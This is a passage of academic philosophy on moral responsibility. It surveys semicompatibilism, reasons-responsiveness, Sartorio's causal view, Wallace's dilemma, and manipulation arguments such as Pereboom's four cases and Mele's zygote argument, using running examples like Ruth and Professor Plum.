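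A defender of Wolf can instead say that Joe was able to refrain. Dana Nelkin, whose view is similar to Wolf's, says this about agents in Frankfurt cases, so she faces the same objections as the dispositional accounts.

### Semicompatibilism

Fischer and Ravizza conclude that neither praise nor blame requires alternatives. They distinguish regulative control from guidance control. A person has regulative control over an action if she can either perform it or refrain. Guidance control is the control she shows in what she actually does, whether or not she could have done something else. Suppose a learner driver steers to the right while an instructor with a second set of controls sits beside her. He does nothing, but he would have turned the car to the right if she had not. She has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go anywhere else.

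They hold that responsibility requires only guidance control. Fischer calls this position "semicompatibilism", the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. A semicompatibilist can accept the Consequence Argument or remain undecided about it. Cyr reports in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* that the view appeals to Fischer partly because physicists could not show that nobody is responsible by discovering that determinism is true.

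Fischer observed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can also accept Frankfurt's argument. A semicompatibilist therefore has to say what responsibility does require, and why some kinds of coercion and manipulation destroy it although determinism does not. In their 1998 book of the same name, Fischer and Ravizza answer that a person has guidance control over an action if and only if it comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism".

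### Testing Ruth's deliberation

A mechanism, in this sense, is the process that actually leads to an action, such as deliberation or habit. Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism rather than the whole person because of Frankfurt cases. When Ruth breaks her promise and stays in to read, the neuroscientist's device would have kept her at home no matter what reasons she had to leave, so Ruth as a whole does not seem responsive to reasons. But the device plays no part in her staying, so we should set it aside and ask how the deliberation that led her to stay would have responded to other reasons.

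Call that deliberation M. Following Cyr's summary of the theory, M is moderately responsive if it meets two conditions, both of which concern possible worlds with our laws of nature:

- Receptivity: across a range of worlds where M operates and there are sufficient reasons to go out, Ruth recognises such reasons in an understandable pattern. Some of them must be moral reasons.
- Reactivity: in at least one world where M operates and Ruth recognises a sufficient reason to go out, she goes out for that reason.

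We can apply these conditions by changing her reasons while keeping her way of deliberating the same:

| What is different | Does she see a sufficient reason to go out? | Does she go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she has promised to visit | Yes | No |
| Her friend has cancelled the visit | No | No |
| Her friend rings in tears and begs her to come | Yes | Yes |
| Someone offers her £1,000 to come | Yes | Yes |
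| Someone offers her £2,000 to come | Yes | Yes |

Ruth meets the receptivity condition because her answers make sense together and she recognises the moral force of a promise. Her answers would not make sense together if she thought £1,000 was a sufficient reason to go but £2,000 was not. The phone call alone is enough to meet the reactivity condition. If M is also her own, she is responsible for breaking her promise, even though she thought she ought to keep it. This verdict was difficult to support with Frankfurt's 1971 theory.

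If an irresistible craving for gin keeps her in, she may recognise all the same reasons, but she will not go out in any of these cases, so she lacks guidance control. JoJo fails the receptivity condition if he cannot recognise any moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity because weak-willed people see many good reasons that they do not act on. If responsibility required people to act on most of the reasons they recognised, weakness of will would excuse them.

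Ruth can pass these tests even if determinism is true. P and L entail that she stays at home on a day when nobody rings, but they don't entail that she would have ignored a call. Fischer and Ravizza use this counterfactual only to identify the kind of process that kept her in, whereas an ability account would use a similar one to argue that she could have gone out.

### Making a mechanism one's own

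Finally, the mechanism must be the agent's own. Fischer explains in *The Free Will Revolution* that people make certain mechanisms their own by acquiring beliefs about themselves. According to Cyr, Ruth must see that her choices have effects in the world and accept that other people can fairly respond to some of what she does with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. He adds that she must base this view of herself appropriately on the evidence. This requirement lets Fischer and Ravizza exclude some agents whose responsive mechanisms someone else has engineered.

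Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that responsible agents see themselves as fair targets of resentment also seems to let some people escape responsibility too easily. A philosopher who sincerely concludes that nobody ever deserves resentment no longer meets it, but if he breaks a promise, his theory should not excuse him. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that he probably still treats himself and others as responsible in daily life. This may be true of most sceptics, but a sceptic whose feelings changed along with his opinions would remain a counterexample.

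### What counts as the same mechanism

The tests require M to operate in other possible worlds, so we need to know what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule and rely on our judgement about particular cases. But the result can depend on how we describe M. If M includes the complete state of Ruth's brain and everything that affects it, then in a deterministic world M always leads her to stay in, and she is not responsive. If M is just "whatever happens in her head", it covers the device as well as her deliberation.

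They exclude any description that already implies the action, such as "deliberation followed by staying at home". A defender can add that the reasons Ruth encounters are inputs to the mechanism, not parts of it. A thermostat is the same mechanism whether the room is warm or cold, and we learn how it works by changing the temperature. This is a good answer to the worry about the narrowest descriptions, but a weaker one when a reason changes how a person thinks, as a sudden fright can.

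Mele used a case of this sort in 2000 to argue that weak reactivity is too weak. He imagined a man with agoraphobia so severe that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, although he would leave if his house were on fire. Suppose Ruth's phobia is like that. She fully understands why she should keep her promise, and she would act on one reason to leave, a fire. So she passes both tests, but it seems wrong to blame her for staying in.

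Fischer and Ravizza had defended weak reactivity by arguing that it is "all of a piece". They thought that if a mechanism would lead someone to act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can lead her to act on any such reason. The phobia makes this hard to believe, because a fire might overcome a dread that no promise could. They also suggest that a very strong reason can give a person extra energy or focus, so that a different mechanism operates. Ruth's flight from the fire would then not be evidence about the mechanism that kept her in. But in the case where she has no phobia, her friend's tears might give her extra energy too. Without a rule for identifying mechanisms, we seem to be choosing the description that gives the verdict we want.

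A better requirement is that Ruth react to a reasonable range of reasons, including some not much stronger than the one she ignored. This requirement excuses her when she has the phobia but not when she is merely absorbed in her novel. The boundary will be vague, but phobias and temptations do vary in strength.

An incompatibilist will still ask whether Ruth could have acted on the promise itself, with everything else the same. Fischer and Ravizza say only that her mechanism has a general capacity to respond to such reasons, not that she had the power to do otherwise. John Maier argued in 2015 that this position may be inconsistent. He defines a general ability to do something as having the option of doing it in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. If determinism means that nobody ever has the option of doing otherwise, it seems to remove the general capacity too. Cyr replies that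 "option" is ambiguous, and that a semicompatibilist can define general abilities using a kind of option that does not have to be compatible with the entire past and the laws. This removes the inconsistency, but the semicompatibilist then has to decide which facts to hold fixed, just as a defender of an ability account does.

### Sartorio on absent reasons

In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio tries to do without mechanisms. She holds that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the action, and that these include the absence of reasons to act differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would have switched to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to. One cause of his playing the banjo is that Hendrix has not asked.

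On this view, Ruth stays in partly because she wants to read and partly because her friend has not rung in tears, nobody has offered her £1,000, and so on. When she has the phobia, she stays in because of her dread, and the absence of a call or an offer plays no part. The two cases therefore differ in what actually causes her to stay, and we don't need to decide whether the same mechanism would have operated if someone had rung.

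The device in Ruth's brain makes this harder to maintain. If her friend had rung, the device would have kept her in, so her staying does not depend on the absence of a call. Sartorio must say that the absence is a cause anyway. This is plausible, because a gunman's shot can cause a death even if a second gunman would have fired had the first missed. But some philosophers deny that absences cause anything, and those who accept such causes still need a way to tell which absences matter. The obvious method is to set the device aside and ask what Ruth would have done if her friend had rung, which is Fischer and Ravizza's test. Sartorio can treat the answer as evidence about the actual causes and say that only the causes make Ruth free. Sartorio's theory then avoids the problem of identifying mechanisms but relies on a disputed view of causation.

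### Wallace's dilemma

Wallace (2023), in *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism*, objects to any account that reduces the ability needed for free will to dispositions. He starts from a contrast drawn by van Inwagen. Someone who knows French cannot help understanding it when she hears it, but no circumstances simply make her speak it. She settles whether to speak. A glass does not settle whether it breaks, which was also Clarke's point about the vase. An atom does not settle whether it decays either, so a libertarian who reduced free will to indeterministic dispositions would face the same objection.

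A compatibilist may answer that the relevant dispositions involve the agent's own activity. Wallace replies that this activity must be either the response or the stimulus, and that neither works:

- Suppose Ruth is disposed to choose in line with the reasons she recognises, so that her choice is the response. She does not settle which reasons she recognises, and her choice then follows as a reaction to them. If we say instead that she responds by exercising an ability to choose, we have used an ability to explain an ability.
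- Suppose she is disposed to respond to reasons when she tries to, so that her trying is the stimulus. If an earlier disposition produces the trying, she does not settle whether she tries. If she exercises an ability to try, that ability still needs an explanation.

In both cases, bringing in an unexplained ability defeats the purpose of the reduction, which was to show that the ability is compatible with determinism. Wallace thinks Vihvelin's account faces the problem about trying, and Fischer and Ravizza's faces the problem about choosing. Giving up the ability to do otherwise does not help Fischer and Ravizza, because the dilemma concerns how an agent settles what she actually does. But Michael McKenna denies that they meant to reduce abilities to dispositions. If he is right, they can treat the counterfactual tests as evidence that Ruth has an ability to respond to reasons, not as a definition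 of it.

Wolf already takes this approach. She says a person is able to do something when they have the necessary capacities, skills and knowledge and nothing prevents them from using these, but she does not offer this as a reduction. Her account therefore escapes the dilemma, though Wallace warns that the part of the ability she leaves unexplained might require indeterminism. Sartorio's theory also escapes the dilemma, because it does not rely on abilities. Wallace regards this as a drawback, since people naturally think they are free because of some special ability.

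A reductive compatibilist can also challenge the first half of the dilemma. A juror may be unable to avoid noticing that the evidence is weak, but she still settles her verdict by weighing it. She would not have more control if she could choose which reasons to notice. If settling a question consists in weighing reasons and choosing accordingly, the ability to settle it may be nothing more than a disposition to do this. Wallace will object that this leaves out the agent's part, but he presents the omission as a weakness of the reductive theories, not a refutation.

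## Manipulated agents

A manipulation argument starts from an agent whose motives someone else has engineered, and concludes that a determined agent is no freer than she is. For example, another person might secretly arrange how much weight she gives to each reason. She would still weigh her reasons and choose accordingly, so she may seem to have all the control that freedom requires.

The argument threatens both ability accounts and self-governance accounts, because an engineered agent can satisfy the conditions of either. Most of these conditions concern what an agent is like when she acts, not how she came to be that way.

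### Pereboom's four cases

The best-known version is the four-case argument of Derk Pereboom, a sceptic who thinks that nobody ever deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out its 2014 form. In each case, the same process in Professor Plum's brain produces his decision to kill White for his own advantage, and the cases differ only in the history of that process.

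| Case | Why Plum reasons so selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just before he begins to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that he will then decide to kill White, and he would not have done so without their intervention. |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he would reason this way in these circumstances. |
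| 3 | His community trained him to be selfish before he was able to prevent or alter the training. |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature led to the same reasoning. |

Pereboom stipulates that Plum always meets the leading compatibilist conditions, including Frankfurt's and the requirement of responsiveness to reasons. His desire to kill White is not irresistible. He is often selfish, so the decision is not out of character, though he usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weak. The argument then runs:

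1. Plum is not responsible for his decision in Case 1.
2. There is no difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 that could make him responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. Therefore, Plum is not responsible in Case 4.

Pereboom supports the second premise by arguing that it cannot matter whether the neuroscientists act a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He also finds no relevant difference between their programming and the community's training. Nobody else brings about the decision in Case 4, but he thinks this is irrelevant too, because Plum would still not be responsible if a machine that had formed by chance had put his brain into the same state. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision. The same would be true of everyone's decisions in a deterministic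 world.

In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Several critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution*, objected that such a Plum would hardly be an agent. Pereboom introduced the button in reply. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares its effect to that of bad news. Someone who behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost is still acting as an agent. Pereboom also imagines that the effect can be measured, that it takes 15 units of egoism to ensure that Plum will kill White, and that the neuroscientists induce 15. If Plum had just received a generous pay rise, it would have taken 16, so with 15 he would have spared her.

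### Incomplete conditions and incompatibilism

If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, the conditions he satisfies there are not sufficient for responsibility, and compatibilists need to add one that he fails. To show that no determined agent is responsible, Pereboom also needs the second premise, which rules out any such addition. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, point out that some philosophers use these cases only to refute a particular theory, such as Frankfurt's, while others use them to try to show that determinism itself explains why nobody in a deterministic world is free.

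This last claim is harder to defend when the manipulation leaves something to chance. Suppose there is a tiny undetermined chance that Plum will faint just before he decides. He does not faint, and he decides to kill White. His decision was not determined, but the manipulation seems to excuse him as much as before. Mele has described more elaborate cases in which a brainwashed agent could have chosen a different victim given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If these agents are not responsible either, determinism cannot be the whole explanation. A sceptic like Pereboom may welcome this result, since he does not think that indeterminism of this kind would make anyone responsible. It is more awkward for a libertarian, who has to explain why manipulation excuses these agents when other undetermined agents are responsible for what they do.

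### Mele's zygote argument

In Mele's story, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its complete state. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She therefore assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will bring about the event by performing an action, A. Ernie grows up, thinks the matter over rationally and does A. The argument is:

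1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie does not do A freely and is not responsible for it.
2. There is no relevant difference between Ernie and someone whose zygote came about in the normal way in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

Pereboom moves to the ordinary case gradually, whereas Mele's argument does so in one step. Diana also finishes her work before Ernie exists, so strictly speaking she does not manipulate him. She never overrides his values or interferes with his thinking. The adult Ernie is therefore much like anyone else, which makes the second premise more plausible than its counterpart in Pereboom's argument, but also makes it less obvious that Ernie is not responsible. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's judgements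 about such cases do not support the argument.

Mele originally concluded from the zygote argument that determinism rules out free will. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, denies that this follows from the premises. Even if determined agents are never free, determinism may not be what makes them unfree. If free will were impossible for everyone, both premises could be true although determinism had nothing to do with anyone's lack of freedom.

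Now suppose someone with Diana's powers wanted Ruth to be at home today and designed her zygote accordingly. As before, Ruth breaks her promise to visit her friend and stays in to finish a novel, with the door open and no phobia or device keeping her there. A tearful phone call from her friend would still have brought her out. She is glad to be someone who puts books before appointments, as her designer foresaw. If an ability account or a self-governance account implies that an ordinary determined Ruth stays in freely, it seems to imply the same about this one. Yet we may feel that her decision really belongs to the designer.

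### A history that bypassed the agent

Michael McKenna named the two main kinds of reply. A soft-line reply identifies a relevant difference between manipulated agents and ordinary determined ones, and a hard-line reply accepts that manipulated agents can be responsible.

One soft-line reply appeals to the agent's history. In another pair of cases from Mele, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he freely set out to get rid of his scruples, and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck and Sally have similar motives and similar capacities to reason about them, but many people would hold only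 Chuck responsible. The obvious explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess and revise her own values.

On this view, responsibility depends on history in the way a sunburn does, a comparison taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A burn that looks exactly like a sunburn is not one unless the sun caused it. Fischer and Ravizza build history into their account by requiring that people come to own their mechanisms in a suitable way. Ishtiyaque Haji instead requires that an agent's values be authentically hers, not the product of indoctrination or implantation. These theories can excuse Sally without excusing everyone in a deterministic world, because most people acquire their values gradually and have some chance to question them.

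Defenders of the historical reply have much more trouble with Ruth's designer. He bypassed none of her capacities, since she did not yet have any. She formed her values as other people do, by reading, arguing and making mistakes. Pereboom adds that manipulators could also cause an agent to go through whatever process of taking responsibility Fischer and Ravizza require. The historical reply therefore seems to imply that the designed Ruth is responsible.

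Fischer accepts this kind of verdict. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way. Fischer thinks that even if they had very specific intentions about what their child would do thirty years later, those intentions would be irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie was responsible for doing it. He then asks us to consider Diana's case in light of that judgement. His argument is persuasive in Ruth's case. Her friend has been waiting for her, and the fact that somebody had hoped for this before Ruth was born would be a strange excuse.

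### Another person's control

Other compatibilists think that manipulation differs from ordinary determinism because it involves a manipulator. The neuroscientists use Plum as a tool, whereas the distant past has no aims. Compatibilists who give this reply can excuse the designed Ruth as well as Sally. Eddy Nahmias has suggested that control by another person might matter because we assume that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have made him more egoistic to get the result they wanted. In an ordinary deterministic world, a kinder Plum might have spared White, because nothing would have compensated for his kindness. Pereboom answers by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units, and he still thinks that Plum is not responsible.

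The hardest case for this reply has no manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. She too wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. If Sally has an excuse, Natalie seems to have the same one, though nobody controlled her.

A compatibilist could combine the two replies, so that Natalie's history excuses her and the designer's control excuses Ruth. Accepting more than one kind of excuse is not a problem. The combination also avoids an obvious counterexample, because if natural forces had assembled Ruth's zygote without any designer, her origin would have been much like everyone else's. But oddly, if two women had exactly the same genes, upbringing and thoughts, and only one had a designer, the combined view would excuse only the one with a designer, although the designer's plan made no difference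 to anything she ever thought or did.

Vihvelin argues that the intuition about manipulated agents cannot support incompatibilism either way. Suppose we excuse Plum because we see him as the neuroscientists' tool. If being a tool does excuse him, he differs in a relevant way from an ordinary determined agent. If it does not, our intuition rests on a mistake and is not evidence. Pereboom's stated aim suggests a reply. He thinks that in everyday life we blame people without considering whether their actions have deterministic causes, and that a manipulator makes such causes hard to ignore. The manipulator would then help us notice an excuse that was already there. But this reply assumes that we are responding to the causes and not to the person using them, which Vihvelin questions.

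### Masked abilities

Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, offers a reply for dispositional compatibilists. He argues that the neuroscientists in Case 1 mask Plum's ability to choose on the basis of reasons, even though Plum does choose on that basis. Turyn compares him to a swimmer caught in a current that carries her where she was going anyway and moves her limbs just as she would have moved them. The current masks her ability to swim while imitating its exercise. Similarly, the neuroscientists' button reduces the part Plum's own ability plays in producing his decision, although the result looks like an ordinary decision.

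Masks often excuse people. We do not blame a paramedic for failing to save someone if he was handcuffed to a streetlight at the time, unless he handcuffed himself to avoid helping. Turyn proposes that a mask removes or reduces blame when it actually interferes with the relevant ability and the agent is not responsible for its presence. He argues that determinism is not a mask. If it were, then whenever a fragile glass survived a fall in a deterministic world, something would have masked its fragility, which is absurd.

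The programmed Plum of Case 2 has no masked abilities, and neither does the designed Ruth. Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible in Case 2. He thinks this does little damage to his view, because the argument's force comes from Case 1, where the intuition that Plum is not responsible is strongest. His reply therefore blocks Pereboom's argument at the step from Case 1 to Case 2, but he has to take a hard line against Mele and accept that the designed agent is responsible.

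Turyn also has to explain why the button excuses Plum when bad news would not. He says that the sports fan could have taken precautions against his temper, or else that the news does reduce his blame a little. But some ordinary influences are impossible to foresee. Pereboom mentions research suggesting that a bad smell makes people judge others more harshly. If an unexpected smell increased Plum's egoism as much as the button does, Turyn would apparently have to excuse him to the same degree in both cases. He could accept this, since he already allows that Plum is partly to blame in Case 1, but manipulation would then differ from everyday influences only in degree.

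In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone else intervenes directly in the process leading to an action, that process no longer counts as an exercise of the agent's intentional agency, whereas an ordinary deterministic process still can. If he is right, Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White in Case 1, which is hard to believe of someone who has weighed his reasons and could explain them.

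### McKenna's reversal

McKenna accepts Pereboom's claim that the four cases do not differ in any relevant way, but starts with Case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary determined agent. He argues that it is unclear whether Plum is responsible in this case, and that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that he is. If nothing relevant separates the cases, the same is true in Case 1, and Pereboom is not entitled to his first premise.

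Pereboom replies that McKenna has misdescribed the open-minded person. Someone who has not made up her mind about Case 4 should remain open to considerations that might settle the question, and a manipulation case such as Case 1 may provide one. He is right, but she should be equally willing to learn from Case 4. Even if the cases are alike, that does not settle which verdict she should revise. Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who does not share his intuitions need not be irrational.

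The hard line is easiest to accept for the designed Ruth and hardest for Sally. McKenna tries to make it more plausible by pointing to real people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, as some new parents and religious converts report. We do not usually excuse what they do afterwards. He also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices, so we should not expect them to be reliable about cases involving neuroscientists who alter brains. The comparison with converts is imperfect, since most of them can use some of their old values to assess the new ones, while the psychologists left Sally nothing to resist with.

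Some hard-liners therefore concede that manipulation makes a difference, though not enough to excuse the agent completely. McKenna has argued that Sally would be fully responsible for killing her neighbour but, unlike Chuck, not for having become a killer. Others say she is responsible for the killing, but to a lesser degree. Patrick Todd uses this second concession to argue against compatibilism. If Ernie is even slightly less to blame because of Diana, and he does not differ from ordinary determined agents, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. Todd thinks compatibilists cannot accept this. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that they can, since people who are less to blame are still to blame.

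Our reluctance to blame manipulated agents may also depend partly on who is doing the blaming. Ruth's designer would be in no position to complain that she broke her promise, having arranged that she would. Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will commit murder in it. Todd argues that the best explanation of why this God could not properly blame Ernie is that Ernie is not blameworthy at all. But then nobody could properly blame Ernie, and as Matt King has objected, this leaves out what is especially wrong with blame from God. In Ruth's case, it seems better to say that her friend can properly resent what she did but her designer cannot.

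### Frankfurt and the new character

Frankfurt takes the hard line about almost every case of this kind. In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he considers a manipulator who provides someone "not merely with particular feelings and thoughts but with a new character". Frankfurt says the manipulated person is morally responsible for the choices that the new character leads to. He argues that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it does not matter whether they are natural forces or another person's designs. On his view, Sally is responsible for killing her neighbour if she identifies with the desire to do it.

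The encyclopedia's main entry on compatibilism suggests a less exotic case. A willing addict may welcome his craving only because the drug has impaired his judgement about which desires to have. His second-order volition then agrees with his will, as Frankfurt requires, but the drug produced both. Frankfurt must say that the addict takes the drug freely, which is hard to accept even for someone who doubts that we can learn anything from stories about goddesses and neuroscientists.

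Sally and Chuck have the same structure of motives, so if only Chuck is responsible, a purely structural account of responsibility is false. *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* raises the general question of whether one agent can be responsible and another not when they perform the same action and differ only in their histories. McKenna has defended the answer "no" on Frankfurt's behalf, as a position that historical theorists have not refuted. Anyone who answers "yes" can keep Frankfurt's hierarchy as one condition of responsibility, but has to add another about where the hierarchy came from.

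Bratman's account is already partly historical, since it relies on policies that connect a person's life over time. The psychologists have cut Sally's connection with the values she lived by until yesterday, so Bratman can deny that her first murder expresses her own standpoint. He cannot say the same of the designed Ruth, because her policies have organised her life for years.

Historical theorists also disagree about which historical condition to add. Mele proposes a negative requirement, that an agent not have the kind of history that defeats responsibility. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* considers a minimal positive requirement, that she have a history of an acceptable kind. An adult who sprang into existence a moment ago, with values but no past, would meet the negative requirement but not the positive one. The same article suggests combining Mele's requirement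 for mature agents with a theory for toddlers that ignores history. Some such exception seems necessary, because a small child has no earlier values with which to assess the first ones she acquires.
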